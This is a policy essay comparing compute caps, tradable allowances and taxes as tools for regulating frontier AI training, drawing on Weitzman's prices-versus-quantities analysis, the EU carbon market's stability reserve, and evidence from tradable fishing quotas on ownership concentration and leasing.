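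An authority could respond by issuing separate allowances for memory-heavy chips, or for chips in small groups. Each extra type of allowance would split the market into smaller ones with fewer traders. With a single type, firms would shift to whichever chips the formula undercounted, and chip designers would make more of them. Anyone drafting a standard contract for rented chips faces the same choice.

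### What the chips are doing

A carbon regulator doesn't need to know what the electricity was used for. Training, inference and research all run on the same chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts all three in H100-equivalents, separately from the compute each company owns. If a scheme caps only some of these uses, the compute regulator has to know what each chip was used for.

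Christoph would cap high-stakes training and leave inference free, while Bornstein and Bedi propose the reverse. Under Christoph's scheme, a developer short of permits could put more compute into running the models it already has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes inference-time scaling, a set of methods that improve a model's abilities after training. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the capabilities and risks of powerful systems increasingly come from the software around the model and the compute used to run it, as well as from the model.

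A cap on compute is also harder to enforce once a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on a cluster of only a few. A government that withdrew allowances at that point would have to find the small clusters as well as the large ones. Developers can also copy the model, and it may be impossible to prove to another state that every copy is gone. Capping all uses together would avoid having to sort one use from another, but ordinary services would then compete for allowances with the riskiest training runs.

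### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes that a regulator decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on their compute and signs of what the models can do. The regulator would cap the total compute for those runs in each period. Developers would trade permits denominated in compute, and independent evaluators would help set a risk multiplier that adjusts how many permits each developer needs. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme.

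A developer that uses *x* units of compute must surrender *mx* permits, where *m* is its multiplier. Christoph gives no figures, so suppose a careful developer gets a multiplier of 0.8 and a careless one gets 1.25. A thousand permits then cover 1,000/0.8 = 1,250 units for the careful developer and 800 for the careless one. If a unit of training is worth $100 to each, the careful developer will pay up to $125 for a permit and the careless one only $80. Spending on safety therefore lets a developer use more compute per permit, as Christoph intends.

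The weighting also means that the number of permits no longer fixes the physical amount of computing. If every developer earns a multiplier of 0.8, 1,000 permits allow 1,250 units. Trading changes the total because a permit that moves from the careless developer to the careful one covers 1.25 units instead of 0.8. The regulator could issue only 800 permits to bring the total back to 1,000 units, but it would have to guess who would buy them and what multipliers they would earn.

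Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose of the cap. If the multipliers measure risk correctly, 1,250 units at 0.8 carry the same risk as 1,000 ordinary units, and the multiplier acts as a trading ratio between developers instead of places. If the evaluators are too generous and the true figure is 1, the scheme permits a quarter more risk than intended. The scheme would work poorly in a treaty between rivals, because each side would want a cap it could check by counting, and one country's evaluators could raise that country's total by being lenient.

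Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and sees permits as one layer alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular applications. He thinks regulators would struggle to define high-stakes runs and to stop monitoring from becoming government surveillance of private research. He also expects developers to split their work to stay below the thresholds. He compares this with banking, where regulators require more capital against riskier assets and banks similarly try to game the risk weights.

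A factory gains nothing by splitting its emissions between two chimneys, because every tonne counts. But if compute permits apply only to runs above 100 units, a developer planning a 180-unit run could stop at 90 and register the rest as further training of an existing model. Adding up the compute from every stage would prevent this. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, would be harder to deal with. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities using 3 percent as much training compute. Regulators would have to decide whether the larger model's compute counts again. Developers might also spread one run over many small sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run produces, though he thinks a skilled adversary could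 hide it.

### Is compute easier to meter?

Christoph thinks compute is an even better thing to regulate than carbon because it is "metered, logged and billed". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* argues that regulating cloud access gives a government finer control than restricting chip sales, because the government can limit how much compute a customer gets and cut it off at any time.

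Bills are a good check on compute use when chips are rented. The customer wants a small bill and the provider wants a large one, so neither is likely to let the other misreport the hours. The check is weaker for a developer that owns its data centres, where the only records may be its own. Bills also count hours instead of operations. A chip running at 30 percent of its top speed costs as much per hour as one running at 60 percent and does half the work. An invoice for a million chip-hours doesn't show whether they went into one training run or a million conversations, and electricity bills can show that chips were busy but not what they were computing. Carbon emissions are easier to check. Most of the carbon in a fuel ends up in the exhaust, so regulators can estimate emissions from fuel purchases.

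Even a perfect meter would measure only compute, not the risk a model poses. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute is useful to regulators because it tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. It would be much less useful if more compute stopped producing better models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and advises against using it alone to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Pistillo and colleagues would use a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and would include a way to update the threshold.

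A crude measure is acceptable when it is used only to select models for evaluation, because an error usually means evaluating a harmless model unnecessarily. In a pure allowance market, a developer with enough allowances may go ahead without an evaluation. The largest runs would probably still need their own safety evaluation, however many allowances the developer had bought.

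## Is it better to cap compute or to charge for it?

A government that wants firms to do less computing can limit the total or tax each unit. If it knows exactly what compute is worth to firms, the choice hardly matters. With no limit or tax, firms X and Y would together use 2,040 units. A cap of 1,000 allowances produces a price of $52 per unit, and a tax of $52 per unit would also reduce their use to 1,000. The treasury would collect $52,000 either by auctioning the allowances or through the tax.

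In practice, a government that taxes compute knows the price of each unit but not how many units firms will use. If it caps compute instead, it knows the amount but not the price. The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows when each kind of uncertainty does more harm.

### Weitzman's formula

Weitzman's model is about producing something good, so it treats air pollution as a shortage of clean air. For compute, the good is restraint, measured in units of computing that firms give up. Firms give up their least profitable work first, so each further unit costs them more, and *c* is how steeply that marginal cost rises. Each further unit also benefits the public less, and *b* is how steeply that marginal benefit falls.

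Suppose the government expects the tenth unit of restraint to cost firms $20 and to do $20 of good, so ten units is the right amount. Each further unit costs $1 more than the last (*c* = 1) and does $3 less good (*b* = 3). The government can order firms to give up ten units, or charge them $20 for each unit they use. Now suppose restraint turns out to cost $2 a unit more than expected. Under the order, firms still give up ten units. Under the charge, they give up only eight, because giving up any more would cost them more than $20 a unit. That saves them $42, but the public loses $46 of benefit, so the charge does $4 worse than the order. If restraint turns out to cost $2 a unit less than expected, firms give up twelve units under the charge. The extra two cost $38 and produce $34 of benefit, so the charge is again $4 worse.

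If the slopes are reversed, so that *c* is 3 and *b* is 1, firms respond to the same $2 surprise by giving up only two-thirds of a unit less. The firms save $14 and the public loses $13.56, so the charge does 44 cents better than the cap.

In general, a surprise of size *s* changes restraint by *s*/*c*. If σ² is the variance of the surprises (their average squared size), letting firms adjust saves them σ²/(2*c*) on average and costs the public *b*σ²/(2*c*²). The advantage of a charge over a cap is the difference:

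Δ = σ²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²)

Surprises of $2 in either direction have a variance of 4, and the formula gives −4 for the first pair of slopes and +0.44 for the second. A charge is better when the cost of restraint rises more steeply than its benefit falls, and a cap is better in the reverse case. Greater uncertainty about costs doesn't change which is better, but it increases the loss from choosing the wrong one. Cost forecasts can be badly wrong, as they were for sulphur dioxide.

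Under this formula, a charge can be far worse than a cap, but it can be far better only when both slopes are close to zero. If *c* falls from 1 to 0.5 in the first example, the charge goes from $4 worse to $20 worse, because when marginal cost is nearly flat, a small error in the price greatly changes the amount of compute used. Weitzman suspected that planners who were unsure of the slopes would often set quantities rather than prices, because quantities are better for avoiding very bad mistakes.

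Weitzman also found that charges have an advantage when there are many firms with different costs. A charge leads firms that can cut back cheaply to cut back more, while fixed quotas don't. But letting firms trade quotas has the same effect, as he acknowledges in a footnote on Dales's pollution rights, so this is an argument only against quotas that can't be traded.

### Does the harm from compute have a cliff?

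Weitzman's examples of a steep benefit curve include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. Frontier training may have a similar danger threshold. If 1,000 units of compute are harmless and a few more would produce a model that no one can control, a charge fails if it leaves firms using 1,100. On this view, the government should cap compute.

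Gradual harm favours a charge instead. A year's carbon dioxide adds little to what the atmosphere already holds, so the harm from one more tonne is almost the same whether that year's emissions are high or low. Stranlund (2009), in *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading*, describes the estimated curve of this harm for a single year as almost perfectly flat. Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap to reduce emissions from AI, but Weitzman's formula would favour a charge for that purpose. They consider a tax of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which other researchers have suggested for data centres, but object that it would penalise data centres on clean energy and encourage companies to relocate. A tax on carbon instead of electricity would avoid the first problem, and a cap in one country would also encourage companies to relocate.

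The tax might be too small to matter. They estimate that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer queries. The tax on that would be roughly $44,000 a day, or $16 million a year, compared with the $3.6 billion they estimate the chips cost.

Nobody has measured how the harm from AI rises with compute. The evidence is about capability, which occasionally jumps as compute increases. Those jumps hint that harm could also rise suddenly, but it could do so even if capability rose steadily, for example if attackers became able to defeat a common defence.

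A disaster threshold is a much weaker argument for a cap if the government doesn't know where it is. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1,000 and 2,000 units. Each unit in that range adds a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, or $1 billion of expected harm. The benefit of restraint is then the same for every unit, so *b* is zero, and a charge of $1 billion per unit is better than a cap. Regulators would probably face this kind of uncertainty in practice. Estimates of software progress differ so widely that a regulator who knew the exact threshold this year could estimate it only to within a factor of about seven next year. Still, few people who fear that AI could kill everyone would accept a price for that risk, and a firm could go bankrupt before it paid.

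Although people argue most about how harmful compute is, uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the result of Weitzman's formula if the harm and the cost of restraint vary independently. If both tend to be high at the same time, the case for a cap is stronger, because under a charge firms cut back least when cutting back matters most. This seems likely for compute, since a breakthrough that makes each unit more profitable may also make it more dangerous. In the example where the charge was 44 cents better, a correlation of only one-third between equally large surprises in the cost and benefit of restraint would eliminate that advantage.

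For fishing, by contrast, Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report that Weitzman later came to prefer taxes to tradable quotas when regulators are unsure how many young fish will join the stock. As fish become scarce, each one costs more to catch, so boats paying a tax on their catch stop earlier in a bad year. Developers paying a tax on compute would have no similar reason to stop, since they would want more compute as their systems became more powerful.

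### Price ceilings and floors

A government can combine a cap with a charge. In *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed a permit market with a price ceiling and a price floor. To enforce the ceiling, also called a safety valve, the government promises to sell extra permits to anyone at a fixed price. The scheme works like a cap until permits reach that price, and then like a tax. Because a pure cap and a pure tax are both special cases of this design, the best hybrid can't do worse than either, and it usually does better.

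In the market of X and Y, suppose a new product makes every unit of compute worth $20 more to both firms. Under a plain cap, the price of an allowance rises from $52 to $72 and the total stays at 1,000 units. If the authority has promised to sell extra allowances at $60, the firms buy 240 of them and use 1,240 units. That price ceiling might be sensible for carbon, since it can keep a year of high costs from bankrupting firms and the extra emissions barely affect the climate. But if 1,000 units was the safe limit, the ceiling lets firms exceed it when compute is most valuable.

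Stranlund likewise shows that the steeper the damage, the higher the price ceiling should be and the less often firms should reach it. With a cliff, the best ceiling would presumably be so high that no one ever used it, which leaves a plain cap. Designers could also create a ceiling by accident. Stranlund mentions that some economists regard the penalties for missing allowances in the American and European markets as price ceilings, though the penalties are so high that regulators rarely apply them. A fine on a developer that exceeds its quota also acts as a price ceiling unless the developer has to make up the shortfall as well. Even then, making it up the next year wouldn't undo the training run.

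A softer ceiling limits how many extra allowances the authority will sell. *Soft and Hard Price Collars in a Cap-and-Trade System* found, in simulations of a carbon market, that a modest reserve achieves most of the cost savings of an unlimited one. A compute authority could use such a reserve safely if it took the allowances from within the cap instead of adding to it. If 1,000 units were safe, it could issue 950 allowances and hold back 50 for emergencies, though the tighter supply would raise firms' costs in ordinary years.

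Price floors carry no such danger, because they can only reduce the total. They give firms a reason to keep economising when demand falls. *Price Floors for Emissions Trading* argues that the best way to set one is to charge firms a fee on top of the allowance, and that this suits international trading better than the alternatives. If a government supported the price by buying allowances instead, foreign holders would probably sell it theirs too.

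### How the EU dealt with too many allowances

The European carbon market had the problem that a price floor is meant to solve. After the 2008 financial crisis, factories produced less and unused allowances piled up. Firms carried 1.75 billion of them into the trading period that began in 2013. *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn* (Budín, 2026) reports that an allowance cost well under €10 by 2015. That was too little to make many firms invest in cleaner equipment. The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which began in 2019 and takes allowances off the market when there are too many.

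The reserve follows the number of spare allowances, not their price. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) sets out the rules:

| Spare allowances at the end of the year | What happens to later auctions |
|---|---|
| Over 1,096 million | The Commission withholds 24 percent of the spare total |
| 833 to 1,096 million | It withholds whatever exceeds 833 million |
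| 400 to 833 million | No change |
| Under 400 million | It releases 100 million from the reserve |

At the end of 2025 the market had 1,023 million spare allowances, so the Commission will withhold 190 million from auctions between September 2026 and August 2027. Since 2023 it has also cancelled any allowances in the reserve above 400 million. WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026) reports that the Commission had cancelled 3.2 billion by the end of 2024. The price has recovered a good deal since 2015, but the reserve can't be the only cause, because the EU also lowers the cap every year.

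Cancelling allowances made the cap tighter than politicians had first agreed, and in 2026 they argued about whether to continue. In April, with energy prices high, the Commission proposed to stop. In October, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to keep cancelling, but only reserve allowances above 700 million (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*). Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions (Votemap, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*). The larger buffer could matter after the mid-2030s, when the EU expects supply to become tight (Kefeli 2026, *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*). The reserve was a tool for removing a surplus, but it came to serve industrial competitiveness and energy security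 as well (Mondaq, *Reforming The Market Stability Reserve*). A reserve of compute allowances would probably attract the same lobbying.

For a safety cap, the reserve has one clear advantage over a price ceiling. It releases only allowances that the authority withheld earlier, so the total over the years never exceeds the cap. But it is slow, because the Commission counts spare allowances in December and withholds new ones eight to twenty months later. If software became three times as efficient each year, a spare compute allowance could do two to six times as much by then.

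### Taxes on tokens and compute

Economists who discuss taxing AI are often more interested in raising revenue than in limiting AI. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how governments could fund themselves if machines could do nearly all valuable work. Wage taxes would bring in less, so governments would first have to rely more on taxing human consumption. Later, if autonomous AI systems produced most of the output and kept a growing share of it themselves, consumption taxes might not be enough, and governments might have to tax the systems. Korinek and Lockwood treat setting that tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the right tax depends on how much people care about the future.

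A compute tax falls on chips or the calculations they perform, while a token tax falls on the output that AI companies sell, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). *The future of tax policy* (2026) distinguishes final services from productive investment. A tax on a chatbot subscription is close to an ordinary sales tax, while a tax on a data centre discourages the investment that makes later output possible. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* uses this distinction to argue against a compute tax, and says the tax's supporters rely on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change.

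That objection makes sense if the purpose is to raise revenue, but not if it is to slow the largest training runs, because then discouraging investment in compute is intended. A token tax would do little to slow those runs, because a developer sells no tokens while it is training a model or using one for its own research. Like Bornstein and Bedi's cap on inference, it might even push chips towards training.

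Tokens are also hard to tax fairly. Replying to a token tax proposed by the investor Mark Cuban, David Friedman argued that a million tokens can contain spam or valuable legal analysis, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Providers also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Mandarin can take two or three times as many tokens as English, and some less common languages ten to fifteen times as many, so under a flat tax per token some users would pay far more for the same message.

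The two purposes need different rates. In the market of X and Y, a tax of $20 a unit would leave the firms using 1,640 units and raise $32,800. A tax of $80 would leave them using 440 units and raise $35,200. A finance ministry would have little preference between the two, but someone worried about dangerous systems would strongly prefer the higher tax. Once the ministry depended on the money, it might also resist later cuts in compute that reduced its revenue.

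Bornstein and Bedi mention a charge aimed more directly at safety. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set time. Unlike a flat tax on compute, this would make careless developers pay more than careful ones. But the developer would have to be able to afford the deposit, so it couldn't come close to the cost of a catastrophe.

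### Who could charge a state?

No world treasury can tax the United States or China, but governments could agree to tax their own firms at the same rate and keep the money. Weitzman later wrote about negotiating a uniform carbon price. One advantage is that governments would negotiate one rate instead of a quota for each country, so they wouldn't have to argue over whether to divide compute by population or by existing chips.

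A government could easily cancel out a charge on compute by returning the money. If it charged a developer $52 a unit and then paid the developer's electricity bill, a rival government would see the tax in the law but no change in how much the developer computed. A state laboratory would be paying the tax to its own government. A charge works by making people who want to earn money use less compute, but a government that believes its security depends on AI would pay the charge rather than use less.

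Outsiders can check a cap more easily than a charge. Weitzman points out that charges are at a disadvantage when a regulator can easily tell whether someone has met a standard but can't measure exactly how much they have done. Counting chips against a limit is a test of that kind, whereas checking a tax on use would require installing meters and inspecting the government's accounts.

This is probably why arms treaties count missiles and why the drafts by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues set limits in FLOP and chips. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also limited countries' greenhouse gas emissions, although each extra tonne emitted in a year does about the same harm and Weitzman's formula would have favoured a price. For compute, each side also cares about how much the other has, as in Weitzman's example of defence and offence, so a cut by the United States does little to reassure Americans about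 China.

That may also be a reason to use quotas that states can't trade. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's model and shows that fixed quotas may do better than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't good substitutes for each other. If the benefit of restraint in one place doesn't depend on restraint in the other, tradable quotas are never the best choice. A government would hardly see a chip in a rival country as a good substitute for one in its own.

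A state with a fixed quota could tax its firms' compute use instead of issuing allowances, raising the rate whenever their total use came close to the national limit. If it set the rate too low, it would break the treaty before it could correct the mistake, so it would probably want a domestic cap as well.

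## What happened to ownership when fishing quotas became tradable?

If governments let firms trade compute allowances, a few firms might end up with most of them. Fishing offers evidence on this, because boat owners in several countries have traded catch quotas for decades. Owners of American clam boats have done so since 1990.

A fisheries regulator sets a total allowable catch for the year, and under a system of individual transferable quotas, each holder owns a percentage of that total. McCay and Brandt, in *Changes in Fleet Capacity and Ownership of Harvesting Rights*, describe how this works for surf clams and ocean quahogs, two kinds of clam dredged off the American east coast. A holder with 1 percent of the 1999 surf clam limit of 2,565,000 bushels could land 25,650 bushels. The clams travel in 32-bushel steel cages, so the holder received about 800 coded tags, one for each cage. An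 owner can sell the percentage itself, or lease out a year's quota by selling only that year's tags.

Before quotas, boats raced to catch as much as they could before the fleet reached its limit. Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski (2019), in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota Program*, describe Alaskan halibut seasons that lasted only a few days. The fleet sometimes still exceeded the limit, and processing plants froze most of the fish because it all arrived at once. For surf clams, the regulator restricted each boat's fishing time, in some years to as little as six hours every three weeks. Owners could not combine the hours of two boats, so they could fish longer only by running more boats, and one owner had 28.

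Once each owner has a quota, nobody else can catch that owner's share first. The halibut season grew to more than eight months after quotas began in 1995. Brandt estimated with a regression that productivity in the clam fishery was about 40 percent higher under quotas than under the old rules. Quotas did not stop boats from sinking, though. Processors wanted clams whatever the weather, and in January 1999 four clam boats capsized and ten people died.

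### Did tradable quotas protect the fish?

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) is the best-known evidence in favour of tradable quotas. It covers 11,135 fisheries worldwide from 1950 to 2003. By the end of that period, 121 of them had adopted tradable quotas or something similar. The paper counts a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 percent of its highest catch up to then. By that measure, about 27 percent of the fisheries had collapsed by 2003, and the rate among quota fisheries was about half the rate among the rest.

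Governments might have given quotas mainly to fisheries that were already healthy, so Costello and colleagues compared quota fisheries with similar ones, matched by ecosystem, genus or species. Quota fisheries were about 7 percentage points less likely to have collapsed, and their advantage grew by 0.37 to 0.54 points each year. In other fisheries the collapsed share rose by 0.54 points a year, so most estimates suggest that quotas roughly stopped that rise. The estimate matched by ecosystem offsets only about two-thirds of it, although the gap is within the margin of error. They calculate that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9 percent would have collapsed by 2003.

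Catch is a poor measure of how many fish are left, because it also falls when a regulator cuts the limit to let a stock recover or when people stop buying the fish. Costello and colleagues say they would have preferred data on stocks, but no global database existed. They think their measure probably exaggerates collapse, which would make it harder to find a benefit from quotas. For anyone designing a compute market, a bigger problem is that the comparison group included fisheries with no effective limit on the total catch, so the study can't separate the effect of the limit from the effect of trading.

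*Fair Shares?* (Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the credit to the catch limit. It reports that boats threw away 31 percent less unwanted catch within five years of adopting catch shares, but that the quantity of fish in the sea changed little. The report is critical of American quota programmes, and its reviewers included a coalition campaigning to reform them, but its conclusion on this point is consistent with cap-and-trade theory.

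### Fewer boats, and fewer owners

Regulators usually wanted fewer boats. The clam fleet fell from 141 active vessels in 1989 to 42 in 1999, though economists who modelled the fishery thought that about 20 would have been enough. Most of the boats that left were old, and some owners had kept them only for the fishing hours that came with them.

Ownership of quota changed much less than the number of boats:

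| Fishery | Period | Change in active boats | Change in quota holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surf clams and quahogs | 1990–1999 | −68% (131 to 42) | −11% (57 to 51) |
| Alaskan halibut | 1995–2014 | −73% | −44% |
| Alaskan sablefish | 1995–2014 | −67% | −21% |

Counting holders can be misleading because it leaves out how much quota each one has. Alaska lost a larger proportion of its halibut holders than the clam fishery did, but it still had 2,779 holders and 1,052 active boats in 2011, according to NOAA Fisheries, the federal regulator. In the clam fishery, the ten largest owners held 67 percent of the surf clam quota in 1990 and 75 percent in 1999. The three largest owners' share fell from 47.5 percent in 1990 to 38 percent in 1995, then rose to 50 percent in 1999. For quahogs, the top three owners' share fell.

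The clam fishery was already concentrated when trading began, and the first decade of trading made it only somewhat more so. The regulator had given out quota free, mostly according to past catches, and the big fleets had caught the most. Hired captains received nothing for the clams they had caught on other people's boats. *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* (Knapp) notes that much of Alaska's halibut quota also went to a few hundred of its thousands of recipients. *Abdicating Responsibility* (Bromley 2009) attacks free quotas of this kind as permanent gifts of wealth to the fishing industry.

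By the mid-1980s, clam boat owners expected to receive free quota based on past catches, and some bought old boats for the quota they would bring. If compute allowances were based on existing capacity, AI companies could buy chips to get a larger allowance.

Newcomers have fared worse over the longer term. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Request for Proposals*, published in January 2026, asks for ideas to reopen the clam fishery because almost nobody new has entered in decades. The council mentions that people have called the process a "one-way trip". Holders used only about a third of the quota in 2025, so the catch limit was no longer keeping newcomers out. They instead face expensive boats, weak demand, and few remaining processors to buy the catch.

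It was also hard to find out who owned what. Clam companies usually set up a separate corporation for each boat, and the official records listed only the corporations, so McCay and Brandt had to ask people in the industry who the real owners were. NOAA Fisheries (2004) admitted that its own data couldn't reproduce the level of concentration that congressional auditors had found. A compute registry that listed only the companies named on each account would have the same weakness.

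### Quota landlords

Some owners of clam quota stopped fishing and lived off the income from it. In 1999 there were 51 quota holders but only 21 owners of working boats. A federal study in 2009 found that ownership of surf clam quota was only mildly concentrated, but its use was highly concentrated because large companies leased quota from other owners.

The best-known argument about leasing concerns halibut in British Columbia, which supporters of tradable quotas had long treated as a model. In *The elephant in the room*, Pinkerton and Edwards (2009) compared lease prices with the value of the catch and the cost of fishing. They found that quota owners kept 70 percent of the value of leased fish, leaving 30 percent to pay for the skipper, crew and boat. They also claimed that "armchair fishermen" leased out 79 percent of the province's halibut limit. *Canada*, an article from ICSF, an organisation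 that supports small-scale fishers, reports the finances of one small-boat trip in March 2011. Lease fees took 75 percent of the landed value for halibut and sablefish, 50 percent for rockfish and 38 percent for lingcod.

*A rejoinder to E. Pinkerton et al., the elephant in the room* (Turris 2010) disputed the 79 percent figure and argued that quotas give fishermen good incentives when regulators also monitor the catch. *Ignoring market failure in quota leasing?* (Pinkerton and Edwards 2010) replied that Turris had played down the problem of leasing, much of which nobody recorded. *The cost-benefit ledger of quota leasing* (Davidson 2010) reports that an association of working halibut fishermen also rejected Turris's figures for what leasing cost them. The number of owners who never fish is therefore less certain than the amount they charge.

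Lease prices can climb this high because skippers with their own quota can pay more. Suppose $100 of halibut costs $20 in fuel, bait and wages to catch, and the boat's mortgage and insurance add $15. A skipper with no quota can pay at most $65 to lease the right to catch it. A skipper whose own quota already covers the mortgage and insurance can pay up to $80. If enough quota owners want to lease more, the price settles above $65, and skippers with no quota lose money on every fish they catch.

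A high lease fee doesn't prove that crews earn less than they did before quotas, because the race to fish used to waste much of the same money on unnecessary boats. The relevant comparison is crew pay before and after quotas, but few accurate figures exist. McCay and Brandt give the example of an owner who receives $8 a bushel for clams but calculates the crew's share from $4, after subtracting the cost of the quota. Owners sometimes made this deduction even when they owned the quota.

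Spiegel and colleagues report that the fishery had about 600 crew jobs when quotas began and about 250 seven years later. The combined catch fell from 7.7 million bushels in 1990 to 6.7 million in 1997, so each remaining crew member handled about twice as many clams. If the amount owners shared out per bushel fell by half, the average crew member worked a much longer year for about the same pay, and nearly all the gain in efficiency went to quota owners.

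Evidence from scallop boats is mixed. *LAGC IFQ Program Review*, a draft assessment of part of the Atlantic scallop fishery from 2016 to 2023, found that crews and fishermen with little quota seem to bear most of the rising cost of leases. *Limited Access General Category (LAGC) IFQ Fishery Program Review 2010-2015* found that the top quarter of owners took most of the profit, but that inequality had declined slightly.

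### Ceilings, owners on board and community quotas

American law forbids anyone to acquire an "excessive share" of fishing rights but doesn't define the phrase. The clam fishery had no numerical ceiling for its first three decades of tradable quotas. In 2022 the regulator limited each owner to 35 percent of the surf clam quota and 40 percent of the quahog quota, which no owner had ever exceeded. Three companies could still own all the quota. Each company can fish up to 65 percent of the surf clam quota and 70 percent of the quahog quota in a year, including quota it leases, so two companies could do all the fishing.

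In the Gulf of Mexico, the regulator capped ownership of red snapper quota at the largest share anyone received in the first allocation. The biggest companies in every species group then leased enough quota to land more than their ownership cap, and a business could own more than the cap by spreading its shares over several accounts. In New England, no one may hold more than 15.5 percent of the combined groundfish quota, but there is no limit for any single kind of fish. Blue Harvest, owned by a private investment firm, held 12 percent in 2022, which was within the cap. It went bankrupt the next year, owing money to more than 2,200 creditors.

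Alaska had stricter rules from the start. Most owners of halibut quota must be on board when the crew catches their fish, and can't lease their quota. This probably explains why the fishery still has thousands of owners. But people who received quota in the first allocation may hire a skipper to fish for them, and some other owners have travelled along without doing any fishing. The restrictions also reduce profits, because they keep quota from boats that could fish it more cheaply. Economists have estimated that the profit attributable to the quota is 25 percent lower for halibut and 9 percent lower for sablefish as a result.

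Community quotas worked when governments gave them away, but worked less well when communities had to buy them. In western Alaska, organisations representing mostly Alaska Native villages receive between 20 and 100 percent of the halibut and sablefish quota in certain areas, and must spend the profits on local development. New Zealand reserved a fifth of the quota for Māori whenever it added a species to its system after 1992. Villages on the Gulf of Alaska got only permission to form non-profit groups to buy quota, and a 2024 review found that many small rural communities still had little access. Price is also a serious obstacle for individuals. A Gulf of Mexico fisherman calculated that he would need to catch 50,000 pounds a year to earn $150,000, and that the quota would cost $2 million. If he borrowed the money at 7.5 percent, the interest would take his entire income.

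A government can also charge for the quota. Iceland takes about a third of the estimated profit from fishing as a yearly fee. Many Icelandic companies own both the boats and the processing plants, so they partly set the price of the fish themselves, and a low price meant a low fee. In July 2025 parliament voted to base the fee on market prices instead, which raised it sharply. Opposition parties had talked for so long that the speaker ended the debate with a power last used in 1959. Companies warned that the change would hurt fishing towns. The fee returns money to the public but does little about concentration of ownership, because a large owner who pays a third of the profit still keeps two-thirds.

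### When one owner has both the boats and the dealer

Regulators in New England compare what a boat's captain reports catching with what the fish dealer reports buying. Carlos Rafael of New Bedford, Massachusetts, owned one of the largest fleets in the region and the dealer that bought its fish. He told captains to report cod and sole, which had tight quotas, as haddock, which had a generous one, and his dealership filed matching reports. Prosecutors said he misreported about 783,000 pounds of fish between 2012 and early 2016. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and went to prison. Blue Harvest later bought 12 of his boats.

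Rafael's buyer and seller had the same interest in lying, so the second report was no check on the first. The clam fishery's cage tags rely on a similar check at the processing plant, but several processors own boats. Compute records have the same weakness when a developer owns its data centre. A cap on how much quota each owner could hold wouldn't fix this. Rafael's fraud ended after he described it to undercover tax agents posing as buyers of his business.

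### Who would buy compute allowances?

The buyers would probably be the largest AI developers and the cloud companies that supply them. Their data centres would already be running on their own allowances, so they could outbid a newcomer for extra ones, just as a boat with its own quota can outbid a boat without any. The firms leasing out allowances would likely be those that receive them for past use but can no longer do much with them, such as operators of ageing chips or developers whose models have fallen behind. If a struggling developer earns $30 a unit from its own computing and a market leader will pay $50 to lease the allowance, the developer will do better by switching off its machines and leasing the allowance out. Many small clam companies leased out their quota in the 1990s for the same reason. When demand for clams fell in the late 2000s, many of them couldn't find anyone to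 lease it.

Concentration could go much further in AI than in fishing because of returns to scale. A clam boat can drag only so much gear, so the economists' ideal fleet had about 20 boats rather than one. A developer can train a model once and copy it for any number of customers, and a larger training run usually produces a better model.

In the earlier example of firms X and Y, each extra unit was worth less than the last, so trading stopped at 420 and 580. Suppose instead that an additional unit is worth $40 to either firm, plus two cents for every unit it already uses. With 500 units each, each firm's computing is worth $22,500. If one firm buys the other's 500 units, its computing is worth $50,000. Those units are therefore worth $27,500 to the buyer and only $22,500 to the seller, so trading continues until one firm holds all 1,000.

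A developer's increasing returns to scale presumably end at some size, because electricity and building sites are limited, some customers will want a second supplier, and rivals can copy part of a leader's progress through distillation. Nobody knows how large a developer would have to be before another allowance was worth more to someone else. A firm might also buy allowances just to keep them from a rival. Fishing companies have less reason to do this when their catch competes with many other fish.

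Compute quotas would also be less likely than fishing quotas to end the race. A fisherman with a guaranteed share can wait for good weather because the fish will still be there, but an AI developer with guaranteed compute has to worry that a competitor will reach a valuable capability first.

Someone who wants a cap for safety might welcome some concentration, since clam regulators found a fishery with fewer companies easier to administer. But those companies also became better organised to influence the rules, and concentrated compute allowances make larger training runs possible. A limit on each company's share would have to count leased allowances and those held by companies under the same control, and the regulator would have to set it before trading began. If the limit matched the largest existing share, as it did in the Gulf, it would protect the companies already in the lead.

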